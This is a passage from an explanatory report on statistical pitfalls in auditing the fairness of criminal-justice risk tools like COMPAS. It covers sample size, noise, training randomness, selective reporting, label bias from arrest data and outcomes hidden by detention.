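The census data that Cruz and Hardt used are newer and far larger, but they are not always a useful test either. When the sample included only Black and White people, the most accurate models for two of the five tasks had gaps in error rates below one percentage point before any debiasing, so there was almost nothing to fix. Chen and colleagues say that testing software in actual use would be valuable, but the organisations that run such systems seldom release their code or data, for privacy and legal reasons.

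## Chance, small groups and the choice of what to report

The benchmark datasets are small as well as old. In a small test, a disparity can appear to shrink even though the tool has not changed, just because researchers sampled different people, reran the training or grouped the results another way.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose that, among people whom police do not rearrest, a tool flags 30% in group A and 25% in group B. The true gap is 5 points, but an evaluator who checks 100 such people from each group will usually measure a gap somewhere between −7 and 17 points. If one sample gives a gap of 12 points before debiasing and another gives 2 points afterward, the drop may be due to chance alone.

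Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide formulas for the sample an audit needs. For a gap in false positive rates, with equal numbers from each group, the number of people without the outcome in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ FPR(A) × (1 − FPR(A)) + FPR(B) × (1 − FPR(B)) ] / (gap − margin)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap that does not exist. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does. The margin is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, here zero:

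n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If the base rate is 40%, only 60% of people count towards this total, so the audit needs about 2,100 people per group. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 2 points needs about 5,800 per group, because distinguishing a 5-point gap from a 2-point gap takes a larger sample. Simple random sampling is also inefficient when one group is small. If group A makes up 10% of defendants, the original test needs about 12,100 people in total, compared with 4,200 if the auditor samples equal numbers from each group.

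Few benchmark tests are this large. In their 2022 comparison, Chen and colleagues held back 30% of the 6,167 COMPAS records, or 1,850 people, for testing. About 1,000 of them did not reoffend, which gives 500 per group if the groups are the same size. A test on those numbers has about a 43% chance of detecting a five-point gap. For an 80% chance, the gap would have to be about 8 points.

Chen and colleagues' use of 50 random splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split draws on the same 6,167 records, and the test sets overlap heavily. A significant difference across the splits is good evidence that a method changed the gap on these records, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for future defendants.

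A county testing a finished tool has an advantage because it can use all its records for the test. The 21-point gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Small groups remain a problem even in large datasets. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of debiasing for a vendor's early warning system, covers more than 42,000 people, but one of its groups has only 42. The true positive rate in that group was 67%, apparently 12 people out of 18, which gives a 95% interval from about 45% to 88%. The researchers reran the debiasing with 20 random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and got the same rate every time, but this does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few people.

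Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be to show one. For example, if a tool flags half of all defendants, it will flag every member of a four-person group 6% of the time by chance, so even a rate of 100% is not significant at the 5% level.

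### Comparing the same people before and after

Debiasing tests usually score the same people with and without debiasing. This makes the tests more precise than they look, because only people whose prediction changes can affect the difference between the two results.

Suppose each group has 500 people without a rearrest, and the false positive rates are again 30% and 25%. Debiasing clears 30 wrongly flagged people in group A, wrongly flags 5 others and changes nothing in group B. The gap falls from 5 points to zero. If the evaluator treats the gaps before and after debiasing as coming from separate samples, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −3 to 13 points, so the change could be noise. An interval based on the 35 people whose predictions changed runs from 3 to 7 points.

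Evaluators usually compute a paired interval with the bootstrap. They draw people at random from the test data, with replacement, keep each person's old and new predictions together, and recalculate the change in the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Without pairing, evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and announce success because a gap was significant before debiasing but not afterwards. With 500 people per group, a gap of 6 points is just significant and a gap of 5 points is not, even though the gap has barely changed.

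*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses paired intervals on 1,000 test documents and repeats the analysis for five training runs. For one legal article, the gender gap did not change detectably in any run. The ethnicity result depended on how the researchers identified the protected group. The ethnicity gap did not change detectably in any run with the 136 documents found by keyword matching, but it did in two runs with the 59 found by name-recognition software.

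### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Researchers normally report a gap as an absolute value, which cannot be negative, so noise tends to inflate small gaps. With 500 people per group and a true false positive rate of 25% in both, the measured gap will average about 2 percentage points. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that this inflation need not cancel when an auditor subtracts one gap from another. If debiasing brings the true gap to zero, the measured improvement will tend to be too small.

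The inflation is much worse with many groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that it affects all the common summaries, including the gap between the best and worst groups. They simulated populations of 5,000 people divided into equal groups. For a population of that size, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, a standard approximation gives these averages:

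| Number of groups | People in each | Measured gap between the best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 18 points |
| 100 | 50 | 28 points |

A developer could therefore narrow the largest gap simply by merging categories, without changing a single prediction.

A developer can also be misled by picking the group with the worst result, debiasing the model for that group and measuring again on new people. The bad result was probably partly bad luck, so the gap will tend to shrink even if the debiasing had no effect. To rule this out, the developer has to run the old model on the new people too.

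Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups, because the effect of noise on it is known exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ²(k) over the groups

Here σ(k) is the standard error of group k's rate, so an evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it. A bootstrap needs a larger correction because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. In simulations with no true differences between groups, the nominal 95% intervals contained the right answer more than 99% of the time with this double correction and never without it.

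The correction changed the conclusion on the Adult census data. Lum and colleagues compared a model's true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which had roughly 15 people in the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the corrected ones included zero, so the data could not show whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

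Noise also affects remedies that correct each group separately. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied predictions of how much a treatment, such as an offer to a customer, changes people's behaviour. They found that subtracting each group's estimated bias can leave the groups further apart, because it overcorrects the small and noisy ones. Their solution is shrinkage, which applies only part of the correction when the estimate is unreliable. In its simplest form,

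correction = estimated bias × true variance / (true variance + σ²)

Suppose true biases vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and two groups each have an estimated bias of 9 points. The correction is 1.8 points for the group whose estimate has a standard error of 6 points, and 8.7 points for the group whose standard error is 0.6. Persson and colleagues did not study classifiers, but the same problem arises when a court sets a threshold for each group from a few dozen cases.

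### Rerunning the training

Training a neural network involves random choices, so the same code and data can produce models with different gaps between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data. The average odds difference between men and women varied widely, while the F1 score barely changed. Reweighing and two other debiasing methods did not remove this variation.

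To find the cause, the researchers varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing only the network's starting weights had little effect, but changing only the order of the training records produced about as much variation as changing both. The records used most recently strongly influence the model, and predictions were least stable for the smallest group, high-earning women. The gap could change substantially from one pass through the data to the next, so a developer can make a model look better just by choosing when to stop training.

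The researchers also found that the problem can be detected from a single training run, because the spread of gaps across passes within one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. Simple models may not have the problem at all, since the 20 identical results in *Fairness Theatre* came from a pipeline built on logistic regression.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses this variation to set a threshold for comparing two systems. If the gap has a standard deviation of σ across training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The difference must therefore exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In one test of speech models, it would have taken 94 training runs per method to distinguish two methods by their differences between accents, which the paper describes as "more than anyone will train".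 The figure of 94 is rough because σ was estimated from only six runs.

A single run can make a method with no reliable effect look useful. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested two adjustments on simulated patients. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, by an average of 29 points. Recalibrating the scores within each group narrowed it in 19 of the 48, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. A developer who tried recalibration once would have had about a 40% chance of seeing an improvement.

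Results depend on training settings as well as random seeds. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran a benchmark of seven training-time methods with different batch sizes, learning rates and network designs. The benchmark's original winner lost its clear lead under other settings, and most methods did about equally well when each used its best settings. But choosing the best of many runs also favors lucky results, so some of this equality may not hold on new data.

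The same study measured the share of people whose predictions changed across models of similar accuracy. On the Adult data, the share was 17% without debiasing and between 28% and 47% with it. On COMPAS, it was over 90% with or without debiasing. A group average can therefore stay stable even when many individual predictions depend arbitrarily on which model is used.

### How much unfairness disappears

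Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training sample. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same records, then measured how often two of the models agreed about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₁ flag the person and B₀ do not. The result is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the COMPAS data scored below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models split about evenly, so a single model's prediction was close to a coin toss.

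The researchers then had the models vote and made no prediction for people on whom too few agreed. In a second version, each voter was itself a group of models, which left fewer people without a prediction. They report near-equality between groups in almost every task, without any debiasing, and conclude that most measured unfairness in these benchmarks vanishes once researchers account for arbitrariness. These are three of their results:

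| Gap in error rates | Average single model | Vote | Vote among groups of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positives, White and non-White people | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Adult, missed high earners, men and women | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

On COMPAS and the mortgage data, the average gap was already small before any voting, and voting sometimes widened it, so it is misleading to say that the gap "vanishes". The gaps of individual models varied widely and mostly averaged out, so only the large ones disappeared. This variation is still a serious problem for debiasing research, because a researcher who happens to start from a model with a large gap can make almost any method look effective.

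The results also leave out the people without a prediction. With random forests, the simpler vote would exclude almost half the people in the COMPAS data, and a judge would still have to decide their cases. On the Adult data, single models had an error rate of 17%. With the simpler vote, the rate was 8% for the people it classified but close to 40% for those it left out.

This work does not undermine ProPublica's finding either. Cooper and colleagues trained new models and compared White people with everyone else, whereas ProPublica compared Black and White defendants' scores from one finished tool. Variation between possible models matters for a claim about a method, but a defendant faces only the model that the court uses.

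### Choosing a favourable result

An analyst can also make a tool appear to improve by choosing what to report, sometimes without realising it. Suppose a tool has a true gap of 5 points, and the analyst tests it on ten separate samples, each with 500 people without the outcome in each group. The smallest of the ten gaps will typically be about 1 point.

Vendors can also choose which measures to report. Chen and colleagues assessed each method on 20 pairs of fairness and performance measures, but a vendor could advertise only one pair on which its method did well. Results also depend on the make-up of the test data, as Li and colleagues found when they compared balanced and natural samples.

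Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, call the deliberate version "fairness hacking". They studied it with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every plausible combination of choices and report all the results. Their models used American census data to predict who has public health insurance. They measured the largest difference between any two racial groups in either the true or the false positive rate.

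Nine design choices, such as whether to include race and how to group ages, produced 61,440 models. The gap ranged from 0 to 100 points and was only weakly related to performance. The choice that mattered most was whether the split between training and test data preserved the proportions of each outcome or race. It explained 38% of the variation in the gap, and its interaction with the cut-off explained another 31%.

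Simson and colleagues then changed only how they evaluated the models. They could compare every racial group or only the majority with everyone else, include or exclude small groups, and use all the test data or a subset such as Los Angeles. This gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 95% of the models, the reported gap varied by at least 90 points. One model had the worst possible gap, 100 points, under the standard evaluation and no gap under another.

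Tiny groups probably explain much of this spread. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, and if only one or two of its members have the outcome, its true positive rate can easily be 0% or 100%. Some of the options are also hard to defend, such as excluding groups, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. A more reasonable set of options would give a smaller spread. But an outsider who sees only the final number cannot tell which options the analyst tried.

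### Designing a more reliable test

The simplest protection is to fix the measure, the groups, the cut-off, the follow-up period and the largest acceptable gap in advance. If the margin is 5 points, the whole confidence interval for the gap should lie between −5 and +5 points. "No significant difference" is a poor standard because a small sample makes it easier to meet. Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the usual test in internal audits, so that the developer has to produce evidence of fairness. If both groups have a true false positive rate of 25%, showing that the gap is below 5 points takes about 1,300 people without the outcome in each group.

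The vendor should choose the method and settings on one set of records, then test the final model once on records not used for those choices. Records of defendants from a later period are best for this test because those defendants resemble the people the tool will score next. The report should include a paired interval for the change in the gap and, if the claim is about a method, the results of every training run. If the recorded arrests are skewed, adding more records will not correct the problem.

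Where several choices are reasonable, a multiverse analysis can show whether the conclusion depends on them. This need not take much computation, since Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their models, about 600, was enough to identify the most important choices.

Intersectional groups, such as older women of one race, are often too small to assess separately. Leaving them out hides how the tool treats them, but relying on their raw rates produces false alarms. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses the same shrinkage as before to move each group's estimate towards the overall rate, with small groups moving the most. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 10 of 20 people in one subgroup, compared with 25% of people overall, and true rates vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of 5 points. The pooled estimate for the subgroup is then about 30% instead of 50%. Pooling can also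 hide a small group that the tool treats much worse, so the evaluator should publish the raw counts as well and collect more records on any group that looks unusual.

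## When recorded outcomes are wrong or missing

Larger samples and better-planned tests reduce the role of chance, but they don't fix two faults in court data. Police make arrests for only some crimes, so rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. And a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The opening example avoided both problems by treating rearrest as the outcome of interest and assuming that the court released everyone.

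### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Label bias means that recorded outcomes misstate the true ones at different rates in different groups. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a new offence. A tool flags 300 of the 400 offenders and 100 of the 600 non-offenders in each group, so it is equally accurate for both. However, police record 75% of the offenders in group A and only 50% in group B, regardless of whether the tool flagged them.

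| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 400 | 400 |
| People recorded as offending | 300 | 200 |
| True false positive rate | 100 of 600 (17%) | 100 of 600 (17%) |
| Measured false positive rate | 175 of 700 (25%) | 250 of 800 (31%) |
| True precision | 75% | 75% |
| Measured precision | 56% | 38% |

The measured false positive rates are too high because offenders whom police never caught count as people who did not offend, and the tool had correctly flagged most of them. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive a formula for this case, which rearranges to

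measured FPR = (1 − ρ) × true FPR + ρ × true TPR

where ρ is the share of people without a recorded offence who did in fact offend. Here ρ is 14% in group A and 25% in group B.

Suppose the vendor tries to close the gap by clearing one in five of the flagged people in group B at random. Group B's measured false positive rate falls to 25%, the same as group A's, so the tool would pass an audit. But the true error rates, which were equal before the change, now differ. The tool flags 60% of offenders in group B and 75% in group A, and it wrongly flags 13% of non-offenders in B and 17% in A. The difference favours group B, whose offences police already overlook more often.

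*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that training on such labels can give "a false impression of fairness". It proves that if labels are wrong at the same rates in every group, equalised odds on the recorded labels produces equal true positive rates on the correct labels. Measured false positive rates can still be misleading. If police record half the offenders in both groups, but 400 people offend in group A and only 200 in group B, the same tool would have measured false positive rates of 31% in group A and 23% in group B, though the true rate is 17% in both.

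### How often police make an arrest for violent crime

Researchers who validate risk tools often try to avoid label bias by counting only arrests for violence, because police have less discretion about whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked whether this works. They took about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states had reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. These are the shares that led to an arrest:

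| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, the records therefore miss more Black offenders than White ones. The evidence on drug arrests that Johndrow and Lum cite suggests the opposite pattern for drug crime. A developer who assumes that arrest records always overstate Black offending and lowers every Black defendant's score to compensate could make predictions of robbery worse.

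Much of the racial gap in arrests for violence comes from where the crimes happen. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. Police made an arrest in 26% of cases in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. A statewide tool trained on rearrests would tend to understate the risk of people resembling Memphis offenders. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues warn that developers who try to fix a tool using only rearrest data may make its bias worse.

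The researchers offer two possible explanations for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers used regression to isolate the effect of the offender's race, the size and even the direction of the estimate depended on which crimes they included.

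These figures also leave out crimes that police never heard about. A national survey suggests that victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Some agencies may also not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

Developers also cannot correct a risk tool with these arrest rates alone, because the tool predicts whether a person will have any arrest over months or years. If each robbery carries a 36% chance of arrest, someone who commits four has an 83% chance of at least one arrest, assuming the chances are independent. At 19% per robbery, the chance is 57%. The gap is 17 points for one robbery and 26 points for four, so a correction requires knowing how often people offend. The FBI data do not show this because they do not link incidents by the same offender. The same problem affects a tool's inputs, since a defendant's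 number of prior arrests also depends on where and how the police worked.

### How much hidden crime would change a finding

An evaluator who cannot measure unrecorded crime can still ask how much of it would overturn a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova apply it to COMPAS with two simplifying assumptions, which they admit are implausible. They assume that police never arrest anyone wrongly and that the records of Black defendants' reoffending are complete. Let α be the share of White defendants who reoffended without being caught. Then, with every quantity as a share of all White defendants,

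(flagged, no rearrest − α) / (all with no rearrest − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ (flagged, no rearrest) / (all with no rearrest − α)

The lower limit applies if COMPAS flagged all the hidden reoffenders, and the upper limit if it flagged none of them.

If α were 12%, the true reoffending rate of White defendants would equal the recorded rate of Black defendants, about 51%. Unequal base rates helped cause the gap in error rates, but equalizing them this way would not remove it. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate for White defendants, corrected for hidden reoffending, would be between 5% and 29%, well below the 45% for Black defendants. If COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders as often as recorded ones, the White rate would be 16%, and the racial gap would grow from 21 percentage points to more than 28.

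This also weakens Northpointe's defence that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both races. Under the same assumptions, 77% of the White defendants and 63% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged would have reoffended, so a higher-risk score would have indicated a lower actual risk for Black defendants.

Findings about calibration are also sensitive to hidden reoffending. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculate that if α were as low as 7%, COMPAS might fail a standard test of racial calibration regardless of which White defendants were the hidden reoffenders. On another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8. Conversely, a tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overstate the risk of White offenders, but it could be calibrated if 6.9% of the White offenders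 who reoffended had escaped arrest. In that case, lowering White offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias could make the tool understate their risk.

The researchers also tested two debiased models on COMPAS data, one trained for equal opportunity and the other made by adjusting a finished model's decisions. For an ordinary model and for COMPAS itself with a higher cut-off, no arrangement of hidden reoffenders with α up to 20% could equalise the error rates. For the debiased models, some arrangements could do so when α exceeded 8%. The researchers take this as a sign that debiasing helps even when labels are wrong. The evidence is modest, because other possible arrangements would leave a substantial gap.

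### Features that make label bias worse

Developers usually assume that an extra feature can only improve a prediction. That is broadly true of predicting arrests, but it can be false of predicting crime with a model trained on arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that developers should leave a feature Z out if, among people with the same other features X,

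average Cov(arrest, Z | X) > 0 and average Cov(crime, Z | X) ≤ 0

or if both signs are reversed. The result is for models in which the feature has a simple linear effect. The condition means that the feature moves scores in the wrong direction.

Arrest records can mislead when police catch a larger share of offences in some neighbourhoods than in others. Suppose two people each have four prior arrests. Police catch half of all offences where the first person lives and a quarter where the second lives, so the first has committed about 8 offences and the second about 16. Suppose also that each person's number of future offences is halfway between their past number and an average of 12. The first will then commit 10 more offences and be arrested five times, while the second will commit 14 and be arrested three or four times. A model that knows the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests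 for the first person, and a judge will wrongly conclude that the first person is more dangerous.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The rearrests were real, but the researchers simulated the crimes because nobody has a full record of them. A model that used only age and prior arrests predicted the simulated crimes better than one that also used the area if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. Adding the area improved predictions if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. Court data cannot show which case applies in a real county, so developers have to rely on other evidence about how police work there.

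Leaving out neighbourhood is meant here to make a tool better at predicting crime, whereas deleting race is meant to close racial gaps. The PSA does not use neighbourhood, but a developer who judged the tool only by how well it predicted rearrest might well add it.

### Changing the label

Sometimes the best way to debias a model is to change what it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's health care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

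Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients the tool selected by more than half, and that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures don't come from a hospital that had made the change.

A standard fairness audit might have missed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same case, models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Equalising the errors in predicted cost would have achieved little, because cost was the wrong target. The later study compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as possible labels. It reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased label.

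A developer who has to use the wrong label can still reduce the harm by choosing features carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the patient data. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients.

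Courts cannot copy the hospital remedy so easily because they learn of most crimes only through the police, whereas hospitals have diagnoses and test results that show illness separately from spending. Surveys that ask people about their own offending provide some independent evidence, but Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues note that these have mostly covered young people in a few places. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that even a small sample with better outcome data would help in choosing features, though it may be too small to train a model.

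Another approach is to estimate the errors in the labels statistically. *COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) describes software that fits one model of the true outcome and another of how it gets recorded, without using any correct labels. The paper demonstrates the software on pretrial data from Prince William County, Virginia. The data would fit equally well if every true outcome were reversed, so the software picks the version in which the recorded outcomes are most accurate. The method also depends on both models having the right form and the right variables. If an analyst is wrong about which factors affect offending and which affect recording, the software will still produce an answer, and more data will not reveal the mistake.

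### Outcomes that detention hides

Correct labels would still be available only for people whom judges released. This is the problem of selective labels. Let D be 1 if the judge releases a defendant and 0 if the judge detains them. Let Y be 1 if police would rearrest the defendant after release. Court records show D for everyone but Y only when D is 1. The overall rearrest risk is

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

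and the records contain no information about the last term. The same gap affects every error rate, as a new example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, flagged, rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Released, flagged, not rearrested | 80 | 120 |
| Released, not flagged, rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Released, not flagged, not rearrested | 320 | 480 |
| Detained, flagged | 300 | 75 |
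| Detained, not flagged | 100 | 25 |

Among released defendants, the tool appears equally accurate for both groups, with a false positive rate of 20%, a true positive rate of 50% and a precision of 56% in each. But judges detained 400 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the tool flagged most of them. If many of those detained would have stayed out of trouble, the tool's actual false positive rate across all defendants is much higher in group A.

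Selective labels also affect training. Judges have information that the tool lacks, such as whether an employer has come to court to support the defendant. Among high-scoring defendants, those whom judges release may therefore be safer than those they detain, and a model trained only on released defendants may understate the risk of detained ones. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the broader point in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that such data record past decisions, which reflect an institution's policies and its staff's discretion.

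### Bounds and assumptions about the detained

The most cautious approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. Group A's false positive rate is lowest if all 300 flagged detainees would have been rearrested and none of the 100 unflagged ones would have been. It is highest if the reverse is true:

lowest: 80 / (400 + 100) = 16%

highest: (80 + 300) / (400 + 300) = 54%

For group B, the range is 19% to 29%, so we can't tell from the records which group has the higher rate. These bounds need no assumption about detained people, but they rely on correct outcomes for released people, so label bias makes them unreliable. They are also too wide to be useful when judges detain many people, but could be quite informative in a county that detains one defendant in 50.

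A narrower answer requires an assumption, usually that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. If so, 56% of the flagged detainees and 24% of the unflagged ones would have been rearrested, and the false positive rates are 35% in group A and 24% in group B. The assumption fails if judges act, as good judges should, on information that predicts rearrest but is missing from the file.

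Sensitivity analysis recalculates the gap under different assumed rearrest rates for the flagged detainees. If 90% would have been rearrested, the false positive rates are 22% and 20%, and the gap nearly disappears. Above about 94%, group B has the higher false positive rate. Whether such figures are plausible depends on how well judges pick out dangerous people from among those the tool flags, which the analysis cannot establish. Without other evidence, an evaluator can justify almost any result within the bounds by choosing a convenient figure.

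### Lenient and strict judges

Differences between judges can supply some of the missing evidence. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) reports that most jurisdictions assign judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. Researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens when a court releases people whom a stricter judge would detain.

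In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this fact in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 20 the tool rates as riskiest. If police rearrested 12 of the remaining 70, but 18 of the 70 the strict judge released, the tool chose better at the same release rate. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also applied the approach to bail decisions in New York City.

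Contraction assumes that the two judges' defendants are comparable, so it fails if a court sends difficult cases to particular judges. It also requires a judge who is lenient enough and has many cases. It cannot test a tool that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained, because their outcomes are missing. In this example, the result describes the combined decisions of the tool and the lenient judge. Comparing racial groups requires dividing each judge's cases further, which leaves fewer people in each comparison.

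Arnold and colleagues estimate the risk of all defendants, including those whom every judge would detain. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone. Such a judge's released defendants would reveal the average risk directly, and if no such judge exists, researchers can extrapolate from the others:

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Share of released defendants with misconduct |
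|---|---|
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 29% |

Misconduct here means missing court or being arrested again, and the numbers in the example are illustrative. The researchers make a separate estimate for each race, then use these estimates to compare how often judges release Black and White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In New York City, judges released White defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. On the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap (62%) remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the rest reflected differences in risk.

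Arnold and colleagues count the 4.2 points as discrimination, whether it comes from prejudice or from judges using race to predict risk. In their simulations, quotas that removed the whole 6.8-point difference could lead to slight discrimination against White defendants, while quotas based on the adjusted estimates could nearly eliminate discrimination.

An evaluator could use the same approach to test a debiased tool by extrapolating separately for the people it flags. Let m be the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone in a group, and let m(F) be the same rate for the group's flagged members. Then

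FPR = P(flagged) × (1 − m(F)) / (1 − m)

Like contraction, extrapolation requires cases to be assigned to judges nearly at random. Unlike many methods that compare judges, it does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would, so judges can disagree about who is risky. But the extrapolation must follow the right curve. If the last few defendants whom judges are willing to release are much more dangerous than the rest, a straight line will give too low an estimate. The method also fails if judges affect misconduct other than through the release decision, for instance if lenient judges order closer supervision. And if the outcome is rearrest, the estimate keeps any label bias in the arrest records, because random assignment of judges does not correct for uneven policing.

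### Decisions that shape later data

A tool that a court uses for years affects who is released, and so it also affects the data for its own next version. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies how to keep decisions fair over time in this setting, with release or loan approval as the positive decision. It proves that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results in the whole population. For equal opportunity, the comparison is meaningless because the measure is the share of deserving people who were released, which is always 100% among released people.

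Their solution is to predict the missing outcomes and track how far the predictions could be wrong. For a gap in the share of people who would not reoffend, for example,

observed gap = true gap + r(1) × e(1) − r(0) × e(0)

where r is the share of a group that the court detains and e is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the predictions overstate good behaviour by 10 points in both groups, and the court detains 40% of one group and 10% of the other. The measured gap is then off by 3 points, even though the predictions are equally bad for both groups. An algorithm that tries to minimise the measured gap may simply exploit such errors.

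To estimate the errors for detained people, the method gives more weight to released people who resemble them. This assumes overlap, meaning that everyone who might be detained also had some chance of release. The assumption fails for the most serious charges. In New York City, judges almost always denied bail in cases such as murder, kidnapping and arson, although these were only about 0.8% of Arnold and colleagues' sample. The method also assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant to the decision, so a judge's private information is a problem here too.

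Valdrighi and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulated recidivism setting based on COMPAS data. Each simulated defendant has an age and a number of prior offences, and the only change over time is that a released defendant who reoffends gains one prior offence. The gap in decision accuracy between African-American and Caucasian defendants was 5 points with the new algorithm, 2 points with a less exploratory version, and between 6 and 13 points with the other methods.

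This is a promising test of the idea, but it provides little evidence about real courts. One rival algorithm had access to all the true outcomes and still had a gap of 8 points, which suggests that each algorithm's settings and training mattered as well as the missing labels. Another finished every run with exactly the score it started with, which is what would happen if it jailed everyone. The algorithm being tested also learns by sometimes accepting people it rates as risky, and its inventors acknowledge that this may be infeasible when the stakes are high. Randomising decisions can also provide missing outcomes, but it raises the same concern.

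### What court records can support

A county can verify some claims about a debiased tool without any of these methods. It knows whom the tool flagged regardless of outcomes, so it can calculate the share flagged in each group. If debiasing was meant to achieve statistical parity, the county can use these shares to check whether it did, but not to determine whether parity was a good aim.

Claims about missed court dates are stronger than claims about crime because the court itself records who appears. Policing has less influence on this outcome, although it is still missing for some defendants because they were detained. A county could therefore reasonably trust a fairness test of the PSA's missed-court score more than a test of its new-arrest score.

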